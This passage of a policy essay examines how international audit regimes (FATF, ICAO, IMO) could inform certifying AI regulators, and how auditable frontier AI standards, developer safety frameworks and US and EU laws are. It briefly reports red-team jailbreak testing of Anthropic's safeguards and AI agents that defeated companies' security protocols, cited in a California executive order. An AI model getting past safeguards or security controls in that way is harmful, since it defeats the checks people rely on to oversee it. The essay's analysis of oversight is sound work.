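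FATF can't give orders to banks. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* explains that American banks take their obligations from US law, and that grey-listing alone does not require extra checks on every customer from a listed country. Banks still consider the lists when they assess risk, so foreign banks may charge customers from a listed country more, ask them more questions or close their accounts.

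### Do the audits change what states do?

FATF credits its evaluations for the rise from 36 to 76 percent, but it has no comparison group, and many governments might have tightened their laws anyway. Independent research provides better evidence that listing countries has an effect. In 2019, the political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker than others to criminalize terrorist financing in the way FATF requires. Listed countries face a real financial threat, since economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP.

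Market pressure seems able to get a law passed in a few years, but it has been much less successful at producing competent investigators and prosecutors. According to AML Intelligence's *Majority of countries deficient in countering terrorist financing, FATF reports warns* (2025), 69 percent of the assessed jurisdictions still had major or structural deficiencies in investigating, prosecuting and convicting people for terrorist financing by July 2025, although FATF had adopted its first standards on the subject in 2001.

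Aviation scores can improve quickly too. *Nigeria Records Improved Aviation Safety Performance* (Izuora, 2026) reports that Nigeria's score rose from 70.12 percent in 2023 to 91.45 percent in April 2026. The second figure comes from a validation mission, in which ICAO checks whether a state has fixed problems found earlier. These missions focus on what the state has been working on, so they tend to raise its score. The improvement may well be real, but one country's rise does not show how states usually respond.

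It is even harder to tell whether the audits prevent accidents. Worldwide, fatal airline accidents fell from 10 in 2024 to 4 in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people. Fatal accidents are so rare that most countries have none in a given year, whether their regulator is good or bad.

### Capacity, politics and unequal pressure

Poor countries do badly in these audits partly because they lack the staff and money to meet the standards. FATF's president says in The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* that the share of low effectiveness ratings in the least developed countries is 84 percent. Cutting such a country off from foreign capital could leave it with even less money for supervision. FATF has responded with tailored assessments, which The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial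 crime threats* describes as a way to put the most useful reforms first. ICAO and IMO use their audit findings to direct technical assistance.

The pressure is also weaker on powerful countries. FATF has grey-listed rich places such as Monaco and the United Arab Emirates, but never a member of the G7. A bank can drop its clients in a small economy. American companies can hide their owners, but hardly any international bank could stop dealing in dollars for that reason. The United States faces enhanced follow-up and some embarrassment, while a smaller country with serious deficiencies might lose investment.

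Governments also decide on each other's ratings and listings, so they can bargain over them. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, and the suspension remains in force, but the members have not put Russia on the black list despite Ukraine's repeated requests. Critics can cite the suspension as evidence that FATF punishes states for reasons other than money laundering, or Russia's absence from the black list as evidence that it spares powerful states.

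A good argument for peer review is that states would probably not admit auditors from a body they had no say in. Even a negotiated report can reveal problems that a government would rather hide, as when FATF published the weaknesses of its most powerful member.

### A proposal to certify AI regulators

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar system for AI. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify that a jurisdiction's oversight meets minimum international standards, but would not certify individual companies or AI projects. National regulators would license and supervise developers, as aviation authorities do with airlines. The proposal focuses on frontier AI and excludes systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes.

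Certified states would enforce the system through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to those jurisdictions. A state might have to impose these restrictions to keep its own certificate.

This last condition is meant to solve the common problem that each state would like others to bear the cost of enforcing sanctions while it keeps trading. A state that kept trading with uncertified countries would risk its own access to certified markets. Trager and colleagues argue that states would then need collective action to avoid enforcing the rules, rather than to enforce them.

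The proposed IAIO is modelled on ICAO, IMO and FATF, but the threat of exclusion would be much stronger than anything ICAO or IMO can impose. This threat most resembles FATF's lists, except that states would write the consequences into law instead of leaving them mostly to banks.

### Who would join?

A country's incentive to join depends on how many others have joined. Suppose a country earns $10 billion a year from exports that rely on AI, and meeting the standards would cost it $1 billion a year. If certified states buy 5 percent of those exports, exclusion costs the country at most $500 million a year, so it stays out. If they buy 40 percent, exclusion could cost up to $4 billion, so it has a financial reason to join. The first members would therefore have to include some large markets. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of states could start and then expand, and that the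 IAIO could monitor firms for states that lack the capacity.

Customs officers would have great difficulty enforcing the import ban. They could not tell by inspecting a car which AI model helped to write its braking software, just as they cannot tell by inspecting a pallet whether it has been heated. Importers would have to declare which AI their suppliers had used, so a system designed to check regulators would depend on self-certification at the border. The parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer faced a similar problem. They restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the protocol, but in 1993 they concluded that it was not feasible to ban products that were made with the chemicals and did not contain them.

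Export limits on chips would be easier to enforce, because advanced chips are physical goods made by only a few companies. But smugglers can still move them, and a country without its own chips can rent computing power abroad.

Trade law would not necessarily prevent an import ban. In the 1990s, the United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the way the United States applied the ban, because it discriminated between countries. In 2001, it accepted a revised version that gave exporters more flexibility, after the United States had seriously tried to negotiate. An IAIO open to every state on equal terms would have a stronger legal position than one that its founders used against a rival.

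### Would states admit the auditors?

Existing audit systems have an encouraging record, since nearly every maritime state has accepted an IMO audit. But those auditors mostly look at laws, staffing and inspection files. To judge whether an AI regulator does its job, auditors would also need to see its records of how it examined particular models, which could contain trade secrets or details of dangerous capabilities.

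Trager and colleagues want national regulators to deal with developers directly, partly so that foreign inspectors don't get access to the technology. This should make states more willing to join. But without inspecting developers itself, the IAIO could mistake a well-organised regulator for an effective one. As a partial solution, auditors could choose a few cases and watch the regulator repeat its checks, without taking any files away. How much anyone can verify inside a developer is a separate technical question.

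The military exemption is another weak point. The same model can write commercial software and help plan a cyberattack, so a government could avoid audits of a sensitive project by moving it under military authority. But without any exemption, the states with the most advanced AI would be even less likely to join.

### What if a leading AI state stays out?

If the United States stayed out, certified states would have to ban goods made with American AI, which could include much of the software and equipment their own companies import. Few governments would accept that, and those that did might face American retaliation. Members could withhold inputs they control, such as Dutch chipmaking machines, but many of these inputs depend on American technology. If China stayed out and the United States joined, the members would control far more of the chip supply, but China could still develop its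 own chips and sell to other uncertified countries.

Neither trade restriction would stop an outsider's AI from causing harm abroad. People anywhere can download a model once its developer has published it, and cyberattacks and engineered pathogens can cross borders without going through customs. A certification system without one of the leading states could not guarantee a minimum level of safety worldwide, but it might improve regulation among its members and give them a tested set of rules to offer the outsider later.

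### What governments have done since 2023

No IAIO exists. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither the panel nor the dialogue has a mandate to audit national regulators. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, emphasizing cooperation and access for developing countries.

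Under some later proposals, international inspectors would monitor the technology much more directly. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft agreement under which states would track AI chips and limit large training runs. Inspectors would visit data centres, whereas the IAIO's would mostly visit government offices. This could reveal more about what developers are doing, but states would have to accept far more intrusion.

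The United States briefly tried a national version of the export limits. In January 2025, the Biden administration announced a rule that sorted countries into three groups and restricted sales of advanced chips to most of them. The groups were based on alliances and the risk that chips would be diverted to China, and a country could not move up by supervising its AI developers better. In May 2025, before most of the rule's requirements had taken effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

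## Are there frontier AI safety standards whose fulfilment can be checked?

Trager and colleagues propose that an international body certify AI regulators, but it could do so only if those regulators had definite requirements to enforce. By late 2026, companies and governments could choose among several AI standards and similar documents. These documents contain different kinds of requirements, so what an auditor learns from checking compliance depends on the document.

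### Results, processes and arguments

Some standards require a measurable result. For example, the core of a pallet must reach 56 °C for 30 minutes, and two auditors with working thermometers will nearly always agree on whether it did.

Other standards require a company to have a management process for assessing its risks, assigning responsibilities, keeping records and correcting mistakes. An auditor can conclude that the company has such a process and followed it in the sampled cases, but not that its products are safe. The same limit applied to the certifier of PIP's breast implants, which had assessed the manufacturer's quality system.

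A third kind of standard requires an argument that a system is safe enough, like the safety case in the new UN rules for driverless cars. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes an AI example, a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. Developers collect evidence on six topics, including reliability and security, and use it to argue that a particular system is trustworthy. An auditor can conclude whether the evidence supports the argument, but two competent auditors may disagree because they have to judge how much evidence is enough.

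Standards bodies started with the easier work. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) found that they had worked mostly on terminology and were beginning to work on management processes. They had done less on standards for measurement and product testing, which would let an auditor check results.

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains why tests of AI rarely give the reproducible results that a conformity test needs. A model can answer the same question differently each time. Testers can suppress this variation by fixing the software and hardware settings, but the test then often fails to reproduce real use. Small changes in the test data can cause large drops in performance, and developers often update a model after the test.

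Bisconti and Galisai would therefore define reproducibility as stable measurement rather than identical outputs. Laboratories would report how much their results vary between runs, and developers would supply a testing environment that others can use.

Two laboratories can reach opposite verdicts on the same model by chance. Suppose a standard allows a model to comply with at most 1 percent of dangerous requests, and each laboratory tries 500 requests. A model whose true rate is exactly 1 percent will pass about 62 percent of the time, so the laboratories will disagree in almost half of all cases. If the true rate is 0.5 percent, they will disagree only about 8 percent of the time. Longer tests would make such disagreements rarer, except for borderline models, but they would not help if one laboratory wrote cleverer requests than the other.

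Someone also has to choose the limit. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard can't do this, because an error rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They would have additional standards set the limits for each sector. That solution fits frontier risks badly, because no sector has an accepted limit for, say, the risk that a general-purpose model could help someone build a biological weapon.

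### The main texts

The table compares the texts that matter most for frontier developers. No published study seems to have measured how often auditors agree about any of them, so the last column is a judgement based on the texts' wording.

| Text | Who wrote it | Does it cover frontier risks? | Would two auditors agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management systems | The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC | Only as far as the company's own risk assessment does | Probably on whether the process exists, less on whether it is good enough |
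| ISO/IEC 42006, certifiers of those systems | The same committee | No, it covers the certifiers' competence and procedures | Probably on most points |
| European standards for the AI Act | CEN-CENELEC | Not specifically, they cover high-risk uses such as hiring | Probably on documents, less on acceptable risk |
| Safety and security chapter of the EU code of practice | Independent experts appointed by the European Commission | Yes | Probably on reports and procedures, less on acceptable risk |
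| Draft guidance from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its predecessor | US government staff | Partly | Probably on how a test was documented, but there is no pass mark |
| Developers' safety frameworks | The developers | Yes | On dates and publication, often not on whether safeguards suffice |

### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certifiers

Many large AI companies already hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Anda Bologa, writing for the policy institute CEPA, lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic, and calls the certificate AI's first global trust mark. At least some of these certificates cover only parts of a company's AI operations, so customers need to check the scope before relying on one.

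ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023. Certification is voluntary, and according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a certificate typically lasts three years, with annual surveillance audits. The standard requires a risk assessment and, for systems with a high potential impact, an assessment of the effects on people and society. It leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law. A frontier developer could therefore examine biological misuse only briefly, and an auditor would have no list of dangerous capabilities on which to base an objection.

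Like other management certificates, this one covers the process, not any particular system, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) confirms. The same work finds only one provision that specifically concerns AI agents, which treats a system's degree of autonomy as a factor to consider.

*CEDAR-42001* (2026) tries to add the missing judgement about the system. Its method starts from an auditor's finding on one of the standard's requirements and adds a separate diagnosis of the system's security, leaving the original finding unchanged. A company can therefore pass the first assessment and do badly in the second. The researchers tried the method retrospectively on an accident involving a Cruise robotaxi.

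ISO/IEC 42006 is meant to support certifiers' competence, consistency and reliability (ISO/IEC, 2025). The final draft has sections on conflicts of interest, auditors' knowledge and the use of outside experts, and a binding annex on how long an audit should take. A minimum audit time makes it harder for certifiers to compete by doing less work, as some pollution auditors in Gujarat did. But the client still typically chooses and pays the certifier.

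The system is too new to have much of a record. *LAAF* (2026) calls the evidence on adoption thin and dates the first accredited certification to 2024–2025. In January 2026, the British accreditation service UKAS accredited the British Standards Institution (BSI) as its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001. BSI also sells the standard. Its *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) links the need for specific competence criteria to how new the market is.

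### The European standards and their delays

CEN-CENELEC published the first standard written for the AI Act, EN 18286, in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard sets out the quality management system the Act requires from providers of high-risk AI, such as systems used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. Providers who follow it are now presumed to meet the Act's quality management requirements.

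An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not have this effect. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) identifies requirements of the Act that this older standard does not cover. For example, the Act requires a strategy for regulatory compliance that includes conformity assessment, and BSI found no equivalent in ISO/IEC 42001 or in the general quality standard ISO 9001.

The risk management standard, EN 18228, is still a draft. *AI Risk Management* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, states that providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but that the draft does not specify acceptable levels. An auditor could find that a provider has no criteria or has ignored them, but would have much less basis for objecting to criteria that are merely lenient.

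Work on EN 18228 began in April 2024. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026, almost 15 months after the listed due date, and gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date. German experts and companies could comment until 11 November 2026.

These delays affected the law. In its May 2026 amendments, the Council of the EU (2026) named the delay in preparing standards as one of the lessons from the Act's first years. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) gives two practical reasons for postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028: the full set of standards was not ready, and several countries had been slow to designate authorities and notified bodies.

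CEN-CENELEC tried to catch up by shortening its procedure. Normally, national bodies comment on a draft and later hold a formal vote. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that drafts would skip the formal vote if the consultation had a positive result. Comments from the consultation would then go into the next version, so a known flaw could stay in the published text until then. CEN-CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary.

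The Commission has also intervened in the drafting. Hennessy and Mügge report in *European standardization in flux* that the EU admits it took part in working group discussions in exceptional ways, especially on fundamental rights. They drew on ten research interviews and many off-the-record conversations, so outsiders cannot check every claim. They worry that such interventions, though effective, may damage the legitimacy of European standards. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that secrecy is also a concern.

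### The EU code of practice

The code of practice for general-purpose AI covers frontier risks much more directly. Independent experts wrote it with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies can use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act while no harmonised standard exists for such models, though following it does not give them a presumption of conformity.

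The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice applies to the most capable models. Signatories must examine four risks for every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. They must write a safety framework, test each model, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and send the EU's AI Office a report on the model. Normally, they must also bring in independent outside evaluators.

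An auditor can check much of this, including whether the report exists and whether the developer hired outside evaluators or explained why it didn't. The chapter also requires measurable risk tiers, mostly defined by a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. But the developer proposes the tiers and justifies the level of risk it will accept. Two companies could both follow the code and stop at different points, and an auditor who thought one of them too lenient would have to challenge its reasoning.

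### American guidance

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and CEPA notes that it has no official certification comparable to that for ISO/IEC 42001.

A draft guide to managing the misuse of powerful models is more relevant to frontier AI. CAISI's predecessor revised it in January 2025. It covers biological and cyber threats and recommends that developers predict dangerous capabilities, measure them and prepare safeguards. In January 2026, CAISI published another draft guide, on automated benchmark tests of language models. It explains how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the result.

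Neither draft specifies a capability at which a developer has to stop, but the benchmark guide could still make a later limit enforceable. Two laboratories are more likely to agree on whether a model has exceeded that limit if they agree on the model version, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and how to treat uncertainty.

### Developers' frameworks: one commitment examined

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. A typical framework names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and describes the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a threshold.

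Under the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches "High" capability in a tracked area must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. In biology, a model has High capability if it can meaningfully help novices (people with only basic training) create a known biological or chemical threat.

Evidence that OpenAI had kept this commitment for a particular model would include:

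- capability tests on the version it released, including tests without the safeguards
- a report on the safeguards, and the decision to approve them, both dated before the release
- system logs showing that the approved safeguards were active from the first day on every route by which customers could reach the model
- results from skilled testers who tried to get around the safeguards, and records of how OpenAI dealt with what they found

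Some evidence would point clearly to a breach:

- a release date earlier than the approval
- a group of customers who received the model without the safeguards and without an approved exception
- internal tests from before the release that put the model above the threshold, although OpenAI had classified it below
- a known way around the safeguards that staff had reported as serious and nobody had assessed

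Two auditors with the same files would probably agree about dates, logs and missing documents, but they could easily disagree about whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help, because how much a person could achieve in a laboratory with its help cannot be inferred from benchmark scores alone. OpenAI avoided that dispute in July 2025 when, as a precaution, it treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology without definitive evidence that the agent had crossed the threshold.

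The requirement to "sufficiently minimise" risk is harder to audit. Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership decides whether it has been met, on the advice of an internal group. An auditor can establish that the leadership made this decision and what evidence it used, but there is no agreed level of acceptable remaining risk to check the decision against.

OpenAI could replace the phrase with a required test result. It might promise to withhold a model until outside testers had spent 500 hours trying to extract answers to ten dangerous questions and had failed. Auditors would then agree more often, but the test might not reflect what real attackers can do. When Anthropic ran a similar test on a prototype safeguard, invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours and found no single method that obtained answers to all ten forbidden questions. When Anthropic opened a later version to public testing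 in February 2025, several participants got through every level within a week.

### What fifty standards experts said

The organisations that write standards are part of the difficulty. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write AI standards, work on competing documents or use standards in government and business. They asked about one case, harmful bias in large language models.

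The interviewees generally thought that international bodies such as ISO and IEC had good reputations and sound procedures, and could play some part. They also described four obstacles:

- Companies have little reason to adopt most AI standards. Railway companies need a common gauge, but an AI model works without any safety standard. Interviewees saw ISO/IEC 42001 as an exception to the low rate of adoption.
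- Technical committees are badly placed to settle disputes about values. One participant said that a standard based on an American rule of thumb for discrimination would be illegal to apply in Britain.
- Participation takes time and money. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process. Another contrasted well-paid company experts who work on standards full time with civil society representatives who struggle to find five hours a week.
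- ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to develop. Including more people can slow the work further, since newcomers reopen questions that others had nearly settled.

Some large technology companies have considerable influence because they can place experts on several national committees. But interviewees described OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies as largely absent, which leaves the committees without some of the people who know most about frontier models. Those people help to write guidance in faster industry groups.

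Roberts and Ziosi conclude that traditional standards bodies should write higher-level rules for well-understood problems and leave detailed tests to AI safety institutes and industry consortia. An ISO standard might require developers to test for a particular danger, while an institute keeps the test up to date. They found that relations between the standards bodies and the safety institutes were still weak.

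The study is good evidence about how standards bodies work, which is hard to learn from public records, but weaker evidence about catastrophic risk. Roberts and Ziosi chose people with varied views rather than a representative sample, and they warn that their case does not represent all areas of AI. Bias also raises more disputes about values than biological weapons do, since hardly anyone thinks a chatbot should help a novice make a pathogen. But publishing a committee's test questions for that ability could spread dangerous knowledge, a problem that bias experts mostly don't face.

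### Wait for better measurement, or write standards now?

The case for waiting is that a bad standard can be worse than none. Once a law cites a test, companies have a reason to optimise for it, as Volkswagen did, and a presumption of conformity makes it harder for authorities to object. Standards are also slow to change, since ISO and IEC usually review them every five years. Mueller and Yoo, who favour private standards, concede that detailed specifications give clearer guidance but become obsolete sooner. An auditor would probably have learned little about the models of 2026 from a limit based on one 2024 benchmark.

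Waiting also has drawbacks. Bisconti and Galisai point out that without a standard, every provider has to devise its own proof of safety, and every assessor has to work through evidence that is hard to compare across providers. Measurement may also not mature on its own. Laboratories learn where their results diverge by applying the same method to the same models, and they have more reason to do so if a standard requires it. In Europe, legal duties already enacted were postponed partly because standards were missing.

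The two sides are partly discussing different requirements. A standard could already require developers to record which model version they tested, how many attempts they made, how much the results varied and who approved the release. It could also require tamper-proof logs and specify in advance which changes require a new test. Bisconti and Galisai propose most of these requirements, and an auditor can check them without knowing how dangerous a model is. These requirements would have exposed several of the breaches in the OpenAI example.

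The case for waiting is much stronger for ISO standards that would set numerical limits on dangerous capabilities, but a smaller group of governments could set provisional limits and revise them every few months. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* suggests that like-minded countries are best placed to agree on safety thresholds for frontier models, while the United States and China might begin with process standards such as plans for responding to incidents. Provisional limits would sometimes be wrong, so giving companies a presumption of conformity for meeting them would be unwise.

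### When the developer rewrites the standard

Public standards lack limits, and the most specific commitments on frontier risk are in documents that the developers can change. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

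Suppose Anthropic had trained a model just after that date without safeguards that the old policy required. An auditor would have found a breach under the old policy but might have found none under the new one, although the model would have been equally dangerous.

Anthropic had a serious argument for the change. If one careful company stops alone, less careful competitors may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. The new version also introduced regular Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, which give outsiders more to check. But competitive pressure was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most under that pressure. If a company relaxes its standard when the pressure comes, the standard is more a description of its current intentions than a limit on them.

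Other standard-setters also lower their goals, as the members of the International Plant Protection Convention did for wood packaging in 2009. But they did so through an international procedure, and a pallet maker could not lower the required treatment temperature on its own.

Developers could adopt some of that discipline and still learn from their mistakes. They could judge each model by the edition in force when its training began, apply stricter rules at once, and delay weaker ones for six months so that outsiders could object. The EU code already requires signatories to keep a dated record of how and why they change their frameworks, which helps an auditor find a weakened commitment but does not restore it.

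OpenAI's framework allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and judges that the overall risk of severe harm will not rise meaningfully. An auditor could verify the acknowledgement but would have little basis for checking the judgement.

A government that cited a developer's framework in law would therefore have to name a fixed edition. Otherwise the regulated company could change the law by editing its own document, and it would not even need the committee vote that worried Bremer.

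## What checking do AI laws and agreements require?

Under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, a large developer can face a civil penalty for breaking its own published safety framework. But it may change the framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Other AI laws use outside auditors or give officials the power to inspect. None of the rules discussed here requires a frontier developer to meet a particular international standard.

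### Rules that rely on the company's own account

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation.

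The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and uses outside assessors. A developer that does little of either can meet this requirement by accurately saying so.

Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) gives the best argument for this approach. AI changes so fast that regulating early may lock in a bad policy, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore relies on companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and it gives public bodies ways to verify their claims. Verification is the weaker part of the law because state officials receive reports and can hear from whistleblowers but have no routine right under SB 53 to test a model.

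New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same model. Large developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days. They must also register with a new office in New York's financial regulator. Penalties are higher than California's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The EU's AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, assess themselves too. Under the Act's "internal control" procedure, a form of module A, the provider verifies that:

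- its quality management system meets the Act's requirements
- its technical documentation shows that the AI system does too
- its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. No outsider needs to see the file unless an authority asks for it. A provider can even decide that its system is not high-risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow preparatory task, as long as it documents its reasoning.

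For some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, a provider that has applied harmonised standards in full can choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body. If the standards are missing or the provider has applied only part of them, it must use the notified body. A public authority takes over this role for police and migration uses. The notified body examines the quality system and the documentation, and can run its own tests. It can also demand access to training data and, as a last resort, to the model itself. Its certificate lasts at most four years, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

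Slow work on European standards therefore pushes providers of biometric systems towards outside checks, but leaves providers of hiring software to check their own systems with less guidance. AI in products such as medical devices follows the procedure for the product, which often involves a notified body anyway.

None of this applies yet. The amendments that entered into force in July 2026 moved the start to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

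### Rules that bring in outside auditors

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires a company to hire one. AB 1405 regulates who may audit. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may check whether a company's controls meet state law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* lists the main conditions:

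- Auditors may not have financial or other interests that would impair their objectivity, and may not evaluate their own earlier work.
- They may not assign anyone who was responsible for the same matter at the audited company in the past 12 months.
- Their written procedures must refer to applicable standards, including those of ISO and NIST.
- They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

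If the state confirms a violation, it can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, the "independent verification organization" (IVO). The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state to consider whether an IVO applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the company it assesses. The company may pay the IVO at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. In June, the bill still focused on a new standards and safety commission, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The law instead gives the work to the existing Government Operations Agency.

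A company's main legal incentive to hire an auditor is that, if someone sues it over harm from its AI, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is a much weaker incentive than the EU's presumption of conformity. Courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, according to lawyers writing for Mondaq. But if the audit found a serious problem and the company ignored it, the audit would be just as relevant and could help the person suing. Companies that suspect their AI has serious problems may therefore prefer not to be audited.

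OpenAI supported both California laws. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that the state was creating its own audit regime while national and international standards were still developing. SB 813 partly answers this objection by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards and to accept equivalent audits where practicable. That should spare companies some duplicate work on management systems, but it helps less with frontier risks, for which there is no settled international standard.

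Governor Gavin Newsom soon decided that these laws were too slow. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he cited AI agents that had defeated companies' security protocols. He brought the registry forward to 2027, set a 1 May 2027 deadline for the IVO criteria and asked experts to propose stronger rules.

The resulting recommendations, published in November, would replace voluntary audits with compulsory ones. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, and companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Licensed auditors would give regulators their unredacted findings, and state officials could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. All of the recommendations need legislation, according to UA.News' *California proposes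 emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

The experts also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, who had told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with companies so that they can keep working with them. The pressure could be worse than it was for pollution auditors in Gujarat, who had hundreds of factories as possible clients. If an auditor can work for only six frontier developers and each pays the same fee, losing one costs it at least a sixth of its income from them. State assignment alone may not solve this, since the Gujarat reform combined assignment with central payment and repeat measurements.

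Illinois has gone further than California, which lets companies choose whether to have an independent audit. Its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo one every year from 2028. This gives auditors a reason to hire and train staff before the first audits are due. The audits' value will still depend on what auditors are allowed to see and how demanding the requirements are.

### The White House accord

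The federal government has chosen a voluntary agreement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

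Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of checking. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor assesses the same controls, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives the reports.

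This arrangement resembles a financial audit, but financial auditors follow common accounting and auditing standards. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories promise to develop standards together at regular meetings, but Crowell & Moring warn that cooperation between competitors may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

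On 3 December, the companies agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The board committees should also hold their first compliance reviews by then. The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before setting the minimum standards for the controls those auditors will examine.

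The accord sets no legal penalties. A company that falsely claimed to have an outside auditor might face a case for deceiving consumers, but one that simply left the accord would lose only some reputation. However, six competitors accepted outside audits within months, whereas Illinois will not require them until 2028. That speed is an advantage if the auditors get good access and the boards act on what they find, but the accord does not require the companies to show the public that either has happened. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would put independent evaluation and internal risk management into law.

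### Rules that let officials inspect

The EU treats general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, separately from high-risk systems. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The law presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

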